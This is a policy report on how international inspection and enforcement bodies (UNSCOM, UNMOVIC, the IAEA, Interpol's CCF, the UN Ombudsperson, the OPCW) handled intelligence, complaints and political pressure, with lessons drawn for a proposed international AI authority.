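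In *Anticipating Inspections* (June 2000), Blix explained to Scoblic and Rice how UNMOVIC would handle intelligence. One official besides Blix would receive all of it and judge it critically, because Blix thought there was almost as much disinformation in the world as valid information. The government that supplied the intelligence would decide whether inspectors could act on it. Blix would throw out anyone he caught working for another agency. He admitted that UNMOVIC had to tell intelligence services what it was looking for to get useful tips, and that a clever service could learn a lot from its questions. Because governments controlled the intelligence they supplied, they could also stop inspectors from using evidence that did not suit them.

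During the inspections of 2002 and 2003, the system protected UNMOVIC's reputation fairly well. One intelligence tip led inspectors to a stash of documents at a scientist's home, but they never found another. Blix told the BBC in June 2003 that tips had led to finds at only three sites, none of them banned weapons. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that letters about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, which the United States had passed on, were forgeries. UNSCOM's experience suggests that inspectors should refuse to trade information, but the Niger letters suggest that they should still accept it, because no other body had the standing to say publicly that the letters were fake.

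### The IAEA and Iran

In 2018, Israel gave the IAEA documents from Iran's stolen nuclear archive, and the agency spent the next several years asking Iran about uranium traces at undeclared sites. The dispute escalated in 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | The IAEA circulates a report on Iran's undeclared sites |
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions |
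| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran's nuclear sites, officers and scientists |
| 22 June 2025 | The United States bombs Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran again |
| 4 June 2026 | The press quotes a confidential IAEA report that inspectors cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium |

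The June 2026 report stated that the IAEA was "unable to discharge" its inspection duties. Its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since February, according to a leaked copy described in Stephanie Liechtenstein's Associated Press article *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Two days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, called the report a "tool of political pressure", according to Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, and complained that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, had never condemned the attacks that drove the inspectors out. His published objection was to the report's contents, not the leak.

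Gharibabadi had already objected to leaks around the end of 2020, when he was Iran's ambassador in Vienna. He promised legal action after Reuters quoted a confidential report on new centrifuges (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*), arguing that the reports held too much detail and that the agency was responsible for protecting them. This is Iran's best-documented grievance about confidentiality, and it does not depend on a conspiracy, because any government that receives the reports can pass one to a journalist.

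Iran's other accusations often run together, but they are three separate claims with very different support.

On 12 June 2025 the Tasnim news agency, which has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published images of what it said were captured Israeli documents. It claimed they proved that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had "fully implemented" Israel's orders. Iran International's *Trump moots possible Israeli strike on Iran, regional conflagration* (2025) describes them as a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the IAEA asked Grossi for a meeting, and emails between that ambassador and an academic. Grossi did not yet run the agency in 2016; he was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna. Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist, pointed out that screenshots cannot be checked for dates or origin and that the pages carried Persian-Arabic numbering. The Jerusalem Post found only routine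 consultations in the documents. Iran International is a London-based channel hostile to the Iranian government, and The Jerusalem Post is Israeli, but even allowing for bias, a request for a meeting does not show that Grossi followed Israel's orders.

The Iranian government was more careful in its own letters than its media were. IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) contains four letters that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wrote to Grossi between 13 and 22 June. Eslami called Grossi an accomplice for failing to condemn the attacks and for remarking in public on the "very, very destructive force" needed to damage Iran's facilities. Grossi said on 13 June that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he did not condemn Israel by name. It is fair to criticise his reticence, especially since he later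 became a candidate for UN Secretary-General, a post that any permanent member of the Security Council can deny him, but it is not evidence that he took instructions.

**Bias.** Iran called the IAEA board's June 2025 resolution politically motivated and said that no IAEA report had found it diverting nuclear material. But the agency had found uranium particles at undeclared sites, received no "technically credible explanations" for them, and concluded that three of the four sites belonged to a secret programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that it had independently checked documents supplied by Israel. The technical findings look sound, but most of them concern events more than twenty years old. The timing of the resolution was political, because its sponsors were the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and European governments'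 power to restore UN sanctions on Iran was due to expire that October.

Days after Israel's first strikes, Grossi told CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. An official working for Israel would have been unlikely to volunteer this. Iranian officials replied that he should have said it before the Board's vote. Their criticism was reasonable, because many people had taken the Board's finding to mean that Iran was building a bomb, when the Board had found that Iran failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material. Inspectors cannot control how a government uses their findings, but they can state the limits of a finding in the first paragraph of a report.

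Iranian officials and media have alleged that the IAEA gave Israel the locations of nuclear sites and the names of scientists, some of whom Israel killed on 13 June. Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025), an opinion article, repeats the claim without a supporting document and calls for an independent investigation. Eslami's four letters do not make the accusation. The IAEA's inspection agreement with Iran forbids it from sharing such information, and no public evidence shows that it did.

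Israel would not have needed leaked agency files to find its main targets, since the locations of Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been public for years. Some scientists' names were public too. In 2007 the Security Council put Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani on its Iran sanctions list, with a description of his work, and in 2025 he was among those killed in the first strikes. More detailed information, such as the layout of an underground hall, could still have leaked, and the agency can hardly prove that nobody copied a file. The best available test would be an outside audit of who had opened the files on the bombed sites.

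The only theft of its papers that the IAEA has itself reported was by Iran, a state it inspects. On 9 June 2025 Grossi said that the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed its highly confidential documents some years earlier (Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025)). A government that reads the inspectors' questions in advance can prepare its answers and clean its buildings. Duelfer told the Washington File (2002), a US government news service, that Iraq had also prepared for inspections, compiling profiles of UNSCOM's inspectors and following their travel long before they arrived.

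Iran has not restored full access since. In June 2026 Grossi said that a deal between Washington and Tehran would let inspectors back in, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no such plans (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)). In October Grossi urged Iran at a Security Council meeting to let inspectors in immediately (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). In November Iran's envoy rejected unlimited inspections while military threats continued, and argued that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Iran let inspectors into its declared enrichment plants until Israel bombed the plants. Other governments may conclude that inspections offer no protection from attack, which could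 harm the IAEA more than any of the forged or genuine documents.

### How the protections worked

Confidentiality rules have the worst record. UNSCOM's contracts did not stop its staff from reporting to their own governments, and the IAEA's reports leak to the press so regularly that diplomats must expect it. The IAEA can dismiss an employee who leaks, but it has no penalty for a member government that does. Outsiders also try to steal information. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. A body that wants to keep a secret from its members probably has to avoid collecting it, or at least circulating it.

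Managed access lets a country hide things that inspectors do not need to see. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, a country can cover equipment, switch off computer screens or limit inspectors to part of a building, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. This has worked well in countries that want to cooperate, but it achieved much less in Iraq. In February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight of Saddam's presidential sites. The inspectors went weeks later, found no weapons, and could not tell whether any had ever been there. A country can also end managed access when it chooses, as Iran did when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

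The IAEA's standard agreement lets a government refuse any inspector, which gives it a defence against known spies. In September 2023 Iran used this right to remove about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, and said it was responding to Western political pressure. The agency had no quick remedy. Iraq had no such right, and when it expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in 1997, Butler withdrew the whole team until Iraq gave way. The right of refusal would be harder to abuse if governments had to give a reason for each refusal and could refuse only a limited number of inspectors. Hiring inspectors directly, as UNMOVIC did, guards against inspectors owing their careers to a government. Blix credited the IAEA's calmer relations with Iraq partly to its long-term international staff.

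Joint sampling has probably worked best. When OPCW inspectors take a sample, the inspected country may keep a portion, so it can test the material itself and challenge a false result. The IAEA sends coded swabs to laboratories in several countries, so it is hard for one government to fake a finding. In 2015 Iranian staff took the samples at the Parchin military site while the agency supervised by camera. Critics objected to letting the suspected country collect the evidence, but the samples still contained two particles of processed uranium, too few for the agency to draw a conclusion. Joint sampling works less well when laboratories disagree. In June 1998 an American military laboratory found traces of the nerve agent VX on Iraqi warhead fragments. French and Swiss laboratories tested other fragments and did not clearly confirm the finding, which let each side in the Security Council keep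 its opinion.

### Inspectors in data centres

Data centre inspectors would see more valuable secrets than UNSCOM did, and those secrets would be much easier to carry away. Miles Brundage suggests in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that inspectors would check for missing chips and for anyone smuggling out model weights on a thumb drive, and would audit the largest AI systems against safety standards. The inspectors could steal the weights themselves. A thief with drawings of a centrifuge plant would still need years to build it, but a copy of the weights is the finished model and can run on anyone's chips. Inspectors could also learn a company's training methods and which armed forces rent its computers. They may not be able to verify AI as reliably as the IAEA verifies uranium, but the precautions against spying are fairly clear. Both the authority and the inspected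 country should be able to take apart every monitoring device, because one government built UNSCOM's video relays and nobody else looked inside. The devices should do their calculations on site and send out only the answer, such as whether a training run stayed under the limit. Governments could submit tips but should receive only the published finding. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would instead give Washington and Beijing everything, since each would insist on doing its own analysis. As a compromise, experts from both countries could examine the raw data together in a sealed room at the site and leave without a copy.

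## Complaints, appeals and courts

Careful screening means an enforcement body wrongly names fewer people, but it won't prevent every mistake, and the people affected need someone with the power to correct the mistakes that remain. Interpol has a complaints commission, the CCF, and the Security Council has an independent Ombudsperson for one of its sanctions lists. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on that list, sued in the European Union's courts, and his case helped give the Ombudsperson real power.

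### How Interpol handles a complaint

The CCF has seven part-time members, and five of them form the Requests Chamber, which decides individual cases. According to the CCF's activity report for 2023, published by INTERPOL, 18 staff in Lyon prepare the files. The members meet there four times a year and decide 60 to 80 complaints at each session. A complaint goes through these steps:

1. A person writes to the CCF and asks to see any data that Interpol holds about them, to have it corrected or deleted, or both. This is free and does not require a lawyer.
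2. The CCF decides whether the request is admissible, which should take no more than a month.
3. Interpol headquarters tells the CCF whether it holds any data. If it does, the CCF asks the country that supplied the data whether the applicant may see it. The CCF has four months from admission to answer a request for access.
4. The applicant usually receives the basic contents of the notice, such as the summary of facts and the details of the warrant.
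5. The CCF questions the country's police bureau about the applicant's objections. The applicant sees neither the questions nor the answers, but often gets 30 days to add final comments before the session.
6. The Requests Chamber decides. It has nine months from admission to rule on a request for deletion, and headquarters must carry out the ruling.

The applicant first learns of the government's answers from a summary in the written decision. The European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA), a group of defence lawyers, considers this fundamentally unfair. Suppose the police tell the CCF that auditors found money missing from the applicant's company. The applicant may own a copy of the audit that proves otherwise, but has no reason to send it without knowing about the claim. In *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), the ECBA asks only for answers that the police have not marked as secret,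 and which the applicant will read anyway once it is too late to respond. The UN Human Rights Committee, which also hears complaints against governments, forwards each side's arguments to the other before it decides.

The CCF has sometimes replied that applicants can consult the criminal file in their own country, though that file will not usually contain what the police write to the CCF. An extra exchange of letters would take time, but so do requests for revision from people who want to answer the government's case after losing. The ECBA suspects that the CCF keeps the practice because national police would resist a change.

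Secret material is a harder problem. In 2023, about 60% of the national bureaus involved in cases asked the CCF to withhold information from the other side, as did about 20% of applicants. The Requests Chamber sees this material. It can count an unexplained refusal to disclose against the government, and has sometimes deleted data partly for this reason. The ECBA suggests that the CCF appoint a lawyer to read the secret material and challenge it on the applicant's behalf.

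The CCF also does not decide whether an accusation is true. Its chair and vice-chair told Interpol's General Assembly in November 2025 that it checks only whether the data comply with Interpol's rules (McHenry and Kamara 2025, *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*). An invented fraud charge that gets past Interpol's first reviewers can therefore survive a complaint as well, unless the applicant can show that the charge is politically motivated.

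A government that expects to lose can withdraw its notice before the decision. The CCF then declines to rule on whether the notice broke the rules, so the person it named has no finding to show a bank or a border officer. Nobody can appeal a CCF decision. An applicant who discovers a new fact can ask for a revision, but the same chamber considers the request. The CCF's statute lets it grant "other appropriate remedies", but it has consistently treated deletion as sufficient and has not awarded compensation.

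### Results, delays and new rules

The CCF admitted 2,586 requests in 2024, compared with 975 in 2017, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024* (2026). It closed 2,717, more than in any earlier year, but still had a large backlog. In 2024, 70% of access requests took longer than four months and 30% of deletion requests took longer than nine. McHenry expected the delays to worsen in 2025 and improve in 2026. The General Assembly had paid for more staff after outside consultants agreed that the CCF badly needed them, and four people joined in the autumn of 2025. An online portal for requests opened in March 2026.

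In 2024, the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF) found that the data broke Interpol's rules in about 60% of the deletion cases it decided. It removed at least 322 notices, as JURIST reported, and faulted close to half of the 194 Russian files it reviewed. Some governments lost because their police never answered the CCF's letters. In the harder cases, which the members decide together at their sessions, the CCF found the data compliant 65% of the time.

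Bromund's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF* reports that the share of data that passed review rose from 26% in 2022 to 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2024. McHenry attributes part of the rise to police bureaus answering more often. A government that replies more often will win more cases even if its accusations are no more honest than before, so a higher pass rate is weak evidence that abuse has fallen.

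Applicants abuse the system too. In 2023 the CCF found an international scheme to get Red Notices deleted with forged documents. Authorities have since arrested a former CCF chair over alleged corruption involving Interpol's refugee policy, under which it deletes notices against refugees wanted by the country they fled. The ECBA stresses that he is presumed innocent. Reviewers who can cancel a worldwide arrest request are targets for bribery, especially by real criminals, who have the most money to offer.

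In November 2025 the General Assembly changed the CCF's statute. The most useful amendment gives headquarters 45 days to tell the CCF whether it holds data on an applicant, since slow answers had caused some of the delays. Other changes address misuse of CCF proceedings and limit which headquarters staff can read applicants' submissions. But according to INTERPOL's *About the CCF*, the CCF cannot review information that national bureaus share directly unless someone reports a serious violation. Moscow's messages about exiled critics fall into this category, and the critics would rarely know there was anything to report.

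The amendments also affect people who write to the CCF because they expect a notice. Interpol often used to block an incoming request about such a person until the CCF had ruled. Headquarters now reviews the request first, and the CCF can judge it only afterwards. The CCF can still order a temporary block, but Interpol does not mention this on its website. It says there that the CCF will take no further steps unless the person files a new request, which someone who doesn't know about a notice has no reason to do.

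Interpol's Committee on the Processing of Data is running a wider review of the statute, which began in 2025 and should take two or three years. In July 2026 the committee asked civil society groups for contributions. The ECBA complains that Interpol publishes very little about who sits on the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the governments that lose most often before the CCF are helping to rewrite its rules.

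### The Kadi judgments

The UN sanctions committee listed Kadi in October 2001. The United States accused a charity he had founded of supporting Al-Qaida, which he denied. The EU copied his name into its own law within days and froze his assets in Europe without telling him what the evidence was. He could not ask the committee to remove his name, because at the time only a government could do that.

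Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he asked the EU's courts to annul the European regulation. In 2005 the lower court ruled against him, holding that the EU had to obey the UN Charter, which overrides other treaties. The court checked the listing only against the few rules so fundamental that no treaty can override them, such as the ban on torture, and found no breach.

In September 2008, the EU's highest court reversed this judgment. It reasoned that the regulation freezing Kadi's assets was EU law, even though it carried out a UN decision, and that EU courts must test every EU law against fundamental rights. A treaty could not remove that duty. The court said it was judging only the regulation and left the UN resolution untouched. It accepted that the authorities could not warn Kadi before the first freeze. But they had not given him their reasons afterwards, so he could not answer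 them and no court could test them.

The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and renewed the freeze. He sued again and won in 2010. In July 2013 the highest court rejected the final appeals and ruled that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have enough evidence behind it. Judges may look at secret evidence that the listed person cannot see, but if the authorities do not produce it, the judges decide without it. The EU had only the summary to produce, because it had copied a decision based on other governments' intelligence.

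By then the judgment made little difference to Kadi, because the UN committee had removed him from its sanctions list in October 2012 on the Ombudsperson's recommendation, and the EU had followed. He had spent eleven years under the freeze. The United States kept him on its own list until 2014.

The timing suggests that the judgments influenced the Security Council, which created the Ombudsperson fifteen months after the 2008 judgment and greatly strengthened the office nine months after the 2010 one. European governments risked having to choose between their duties to the UN and the orders of their own courts. Judges elsewhere added to the pressure. In June 2009 a Canadian judge compared the position of Abousfian Abdelrazik, a listed man, to that of Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. In January 2010 Britain's Supreme Court struck down the orders through which Britain enforced UN listings.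 Switzerland, Sweden and other countries had also lobbied for reform for years, so the changes were not due to the courts alone.

*The European Court of Justice and the International Legal Order After Kadi* (2010), by the legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca, criticised the 2008 judgment for stressing the EU's separateness and missing a chance to develop international law on the Security Council's obligations. Other courts could copy the judgment's reasoning for worse purposes. A Russian court, for example, could hold that the Russian constitution overrides an inconvenient treaty. The danger is real, but European governments kept enforcing the UN list, and the Security Council responded by improving its procedure.

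### The Ombudsperson

A person or organisation on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list can petition the Ombudsperson directly. The Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments and the UN's monitoring experts, then two months in discussion with the petitioner, usually including an interview. Either period can be extended by two months. The Ombudsperson then gives the committee a report that recommends keeping or removing the name.

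The test is whether there is a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing today. Someone who once supported Al-Qaida but has clearly broken with it can therefore be removed from the list even if the original listing was correct, so a removal does not prove that the committee made a mistake.

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end after sixty days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep them or a member takes the question to the full Security Council. Lawyers call this rule, in force since June 2011, reverse consensus. Before then, one government could keep a person on the list by objecting to removal, as the United States did with the three Swedes in 2002. A permanent member might still be able to prevent a removal by taking the case to the Council and using its veto, but it would have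 to do so openly.

By mid-2024 the Ombudsperson had completed 102 cases, and 71 of them had ended in removal from the list. The committee had never overruled a recommendation, and no member had taken one to the Council. That is an excellent record of compliance, but the office handles about seven cases a year and so affects only a small part of a list that has always had hundreds of names. The removals of 2026 seem to have come by other routes, because most of the people removed were dead and the others benefited from the change of government in Syria.

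The Ombudsperson relies on governments for evidence. Some have agreed to show the office classified material, but none is required to. Petitioners are told the substance of the case against them but do not see the classified evidence or the report. A government that withholds evidence takes a risk, because the Ombudsperson cannot rely on it.

Critics mainly complain about the Ombudsperson's terms of employment. The Ombudsperson works as a consultant on short contracts, without the security of a permanent UN official, and depends on the UN Secretariat for staff and money. Kimberly Prost, the Canadian judge who first held the post, raised this problem before she left in 2015. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge, left in 2021 after making similar complaints. The post was also empty for almost a year from August 2017, and a vacancy can stop reviews without any government interfering.

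People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use the Ombudsperson. They can write to the Focal Point, an office that passes their request to the committee responsible for their list. In July 2024 the Security Council let the Focal Point speak to petitioners and gather information, but removal still needs the committee's consensus. The lists differ partly because most of the lawsuits in Europe concerned the Al-Qaida list. Many other lists also target ministers and commanders in particular wars, and governments want to offer removal as a reward in peace negotiations. When the Council gave the Taliban a separate list in June 2011, partly to help talks in Afghanistan, those on it lost access to the Ombudsperson.

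This explanation makes sense for a general who can end a war by signing an agreement, but it does not justify denying a review to a businessman who says the committee has mistaken him for someone else. The gap also lets governments get around the Ombudsperson by moving a name to another list, as they did with the founder of Al-Barakaat.

### Interpol's immunity

International organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits so that no member country's courts can control them. Without it, a court in Moscow could order Interpol to publish a notice it had refused or to hand over its files on refugees. But immunity also leaves people harmed by an organisation without a court to hear their claims.

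Leon Steinberg, who lived in Florida, sued Interpol for defamation in 1977, saying that an alert had confused him with a wanted criminal and stayed in circulation after he sent proof of the mistake. An American appeals court allowed the case to continue in 1982, and President Reagan gave Interpol immunity from such suits the following year. American courts later dismissed a suit by Oussama El Omari, an American citizen, over a notice from the United Arab Emirates.

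European courts grant immunity less readily. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that an important factor in granting immunity is whether people have a reasonable other way to protect their rights. For Interpol, that alternative is the CCF. If judges decide that the CCF is too slow or unfair, they could let a lawsuit go ahead. The ECBA reports that at least two cases raising this question are pending in France, and considers the risk to Interpol's immunity high. Interpol points out that courts or arbitrators in Israel, Belgium and the United States, among others, have accepted the CCF as a remedy.

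In 2015 Interpol paid about 1.5 million euros to settle a claim by Indonesians over a Red Notice. Within a year it created its task force for screening notices, gave the CCF the power to make binding decisions, and stopped people from taking disputes over its data to arbitration under its agreement with France. Bromund and Grossman, in *Why Interpol's Member Nations Should Reject Its New Privileges and Immunities Agreement*, argue that fear of European lawsuits has been central to every major reform since then. The timing of these changes supports their argument, although they acknowledge other pressures, including a bestselling book by the investor William Browder about Russia's use of Interpol against him.

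In November 2025 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that would give Interpol immunity in every country that joins. Its exceptions cover commercial contracts, some traffic accidents and cases in which Interpol waives immunity itself. Disputes over data go to the CCF. A supplier who wins an arbitration against Interpol could enforce the award in court, but a person wrongly jailed because of a Red Notice could not get an enforceable award of damages. By June 2026, thirteen countries had signed the agreement but none had ratified it. It takes effect only after five ratify.

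Supporters of the agreement argue that a global police network needs the same legal protection everywhere. The English barristers Stephen Bailey and Courtney Grafton call it a "sensible next step", but add that courts could still set immunity aside if the CCF does not provide an effective remedy. On this view, Interpol would still have to improve the CCF even if countries signed.

Bromund and Grossman, whose law firm represents people named in notices, think the agreement would remove the pressure for improvement. They accept that European judges could still find the CCF inadequate. But they argue that a government that signs implicitly endorses the CCF, which would make such a ruling harder to obtain, and that reformers inside Interpol would lose their best argument. Bromund and Grossman's own evidence suggests that pressure can also come from outside the courts. After *The New York Times*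 reported abuse of Blue Notices, which ask police for information about a person, Interpol agreed to screen them as it does Red Notices.

The agreement would have the least effect in Europe, where human rights law already limits immunity, and the most in countries whose courts have no such rule. Governments could support uniform immunity but refuse to ratify until the CCF shows applicants the other side's answers, meets its deadlines and can award compensation. They will lose much of this leverage once five have ratified.

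### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Time | Access to evidence | Effect | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | Nine-month limit for deletion, exceeded in 30% of cases in 2024 | Outline of the notice; the government's answers only in the decision | Interpol must delete the data, but national police may keep copies | Anyone |
| Ombudsperson | About nine months, or thirteen with extensions | Substance of the case, without the secret evidence | Sanctions end unless all members or the Council decide otherwise | People and groups on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list |
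| Focal Point | No binding deadline for a removal | Depends on what governments disclose | Any committee member can block removal | People and groups on other UN lists |
| EU courts | Over eleven years for Kadi | Whatever the EU produces; judges can see secret evidence | Ends the EU's freeze, but not the UN listing | People whose assets the EU has frozen |

The Ombudsperson is the most effective of these remedies for the few people who can use it. The CCF is open to far more people, but its decisions have less effect outside Interpol. The ECBA reports, with regret, that the EU's highest court does not consider the CCF's decisions binding on judges in member states, who may only take them into account. Courts are the slowest remedy, but the only one that a government's diplomats cannot abolish by amending a statute.

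Interpol also lets one government challenge another's data, but individuals cannot start this procedure. Bromund and Grossman know of only one Red Notice dispute that went through it, over the former Kazakh prime minister Akezhan Kazhegeldin. In 2002 the General Assembly voted to allow the notice. Critics in exile are unlikely to find a government willing to argue their case before every other member.

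### A review office for an AI authority

Each of these remedies comes after the harm. Idris Hasan stayed in a Moroccan jail for years after Interpol cancelled his notice, and an AI company without computing power could fail long before a nine-month review ended.

The authority should therefore have different rules for stopping training runs and for accusing people. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a company can resume an interrupted run, and the authority can compensate it for the time and money lost to a mistaken stop. The authority could reasonably stop a dangerous run first and have a reviewer examine the case within days. An accusation against a named researcher is much harder to undo, because foreign police and employers will have read it. A reviewer should see the evidence before the authority circulates the name, unless the person is about to do something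 dangerous.

The reviewer would need to see the whole file, including intelligence, and should ignore any evidence that a government refuses to produce, as the EU's judges did in Kadi's case. The accused should receive the government's answers, or at least a summary, before the decision. The office should cover all the authority's lists and penalties, so that nobody can move a name to a list that it doesn't review. It should also be able to rule on a penalty that the authority has already withdrawn.

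Reverse consensus would be weaker in an authority with few members. If the United States and China ran it alone, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, they could agree to overrule a reviewer who had cleared a company in a third country. The power to overrule should belong to a wider group of members, who would have to vote in public and give their reasons.

A person or company that wins a complaint should also receive compensation. The ECBA proposes that Interpol's members pay into a common fund, with higher contributions from countries whose data often break the rules. An AI authority could instead charge the government that made the false accusation, which would give governments a reason to check their evidence first. The treaty could grant the authority immunity only in disputes where the review office can hear the case and award compensation, leaving national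 courts open for the rest.

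## Appointments, money and industry influence

Governments and companies have influenced international bodies through the choice of directors and through donations, usually without breaking the bodies' own rules. A review office can reverse a decision about a named person, but nobody can ask it to reverse the choice of a director or refuse a donation.

### Interpol's predecessor and the Vienna police

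In 1934 the International Criminal Police Commission agreed that the head of the Vienna police would also be its president. This was convenient because its office and files were in Vienna, but it let whoever governed Austria choose the president. When Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the Nazis dismissed the police chief, Michael Skubl, and gave his job to Otto Steinhäusl, a member of the SS. Under the 1934 rule, Steinhäusl then became the commission's president.

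The president of the International Criminal Police Commission, Interpol's predecessor, died in 1940. The sociologist Mathieu Deflem describes in *The Logic of Nazification* (2002) how the commission's secretary asked members by post to accept Reinhard Heydrich as the next president. By then Germany had occupied several of the countries that received the letter. Even the FBI, which was outside German control, stayed in contact with the commission until December 1941, more than a year after Heydrich took over.

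When governments rebuilt Interpol in 1946, they moved it to Paris and stopped tying the presidency to one city's police, which closed the route Germany had used to take control. They did not add any screening of candidates, and in 1968 the members elected as president Paul Dickopf, a West German police chief who had served in the SS.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in 1997. In May 2000 its members unanimously reappointed him until May 2005. The United States supported him then, but in January 2002 it began trying to remove him. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the United States first worked through Brazil, with help from Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for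 arms control, then went to The Hague and asked Bustani to resign, but he refused.

The United States put a no-confidence motion against the OPCW's Director-General, José Bustani, to the Executive Council and lost. A month later, a special session of all member states, which the United States had requested, voted on dismissing him.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
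| Executive Council, March 2002 | 17 | 5 | 18 | Two-thirds of all 41 members (28) | Failed |
| Special session, 22 April 2002 | 48 | 7 | 43 | Two-thirds of those voting for or against (37) | Passed |

Abstentions had the same effect as votes against in the Council but did not count in the special session. The motion therefore passed there with 48 votes, while more than 40 governments abstained. Under the Council's rule, it would have needed the votes of 97 of the OPCW's 145 members.

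Many delegations had a financial reason to stay out of the dispute over whether Bustani should remain head of the OPCW. The United States paid 22% of the organization's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if he stayed. According to *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, a 2013 *New York Times* article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, diplomats said Washington had warned that other countries, including Japan, would do the same. The United States and Japan together covered almost half the budget. Even a delegate who admired Bustani could have decided that the OPCW would not survive if he kept his post.

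Washington accused Bustani of poor financial management and of damaging staff morale. The OPCW was carrying out only 55% of its planned inspections that year, which Bustani blamed on chronic underfunding. He had also tried to remove his Australian deputy. Bustani says he was really removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. That would have sent his inspectors there a year before the invasion, and he believed they would find nothing. Avis Bohlen, a former deputy of Bolton's, told the Associated Press, in a 2005 investigation carried by the Sun Journal, that the Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go". Bolton has ridiculed this explanation. Bohlen also said that the idea of removing Bustani did not start with Bolton, and another American official complained of mismanagement. Iraq was therefore probably the decisive reason for Bolton, but not the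 only reason in Washington.

The OPCW's legal adviser had told Bustani in March that the treaty contained no provision for ending a Director-General's term early. The OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) presented this opinion to the delegates, who dismissed him anyway. Bustani appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision and that no tribunal could review it.

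The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, issued in July 2003, accepts that the special session was procedurally correct but holds Bustani's dismissal unlawful. The judges found the stated reason, a lack of confidence, "extremely vague", and said he had no chance to defend himself before an independent body. They reasoned that fixed terms protect the independence of an organisation's head, and that dismissal at will would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". They accepted that grave misconduct might justify removal after a fair hearing.

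The OPCW had to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005, less what he had already received, plus 50,000 euros in damages and 5,000 euros in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina already held it. The money came from the OPCW's budget, so the government that had led the campaign to remove him paid only its usual share. No OPCW head has been removed mid-term since, though it is impossible to tell whether the judgment is the reason. Heads would be better protected if they stayed in office until an independent panel had heard the charges, and if dismissal then required the votes of two-thirds of all members.

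### Pressure on the heads of the IAEA

Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian head of the IAEA, had also annoyed the United States over Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion he reported, correctly, that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. His second term was due to end in 2005, so the United States only had to prevent a third term rather than dismiss him.

*IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, and Iranian diplomats, and was searching them for material to use against him. In public, American officials opposed a third term for ElBaradei by citing a recommendation that heads of UN bodies serve no more than two terms. The recommendation was not binding, and his two predecessors had served for 20 and 16 years (Pomper, *ElBaradei Set to Win Third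 Term*).

The US campaign to deny ElBaradei a third term failed because the United States could not find anyone to run against him. American diplomats approached 15 countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, and all refused to help, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *ElBaradei to get Third Term*. The United States gave up in June 2005, and the Board recommended him by consensus. The IAEA's procedures were little stronger than the OPCW's, but at the IAEA the United States had to win support for a named replacement, whereas at the OPCW states could help it just by abstaining. A strict two-term limit would have spared ElBaradei the pressure, but it would also have removed a director who had recently been right when the agency's most powerful member was wrong.

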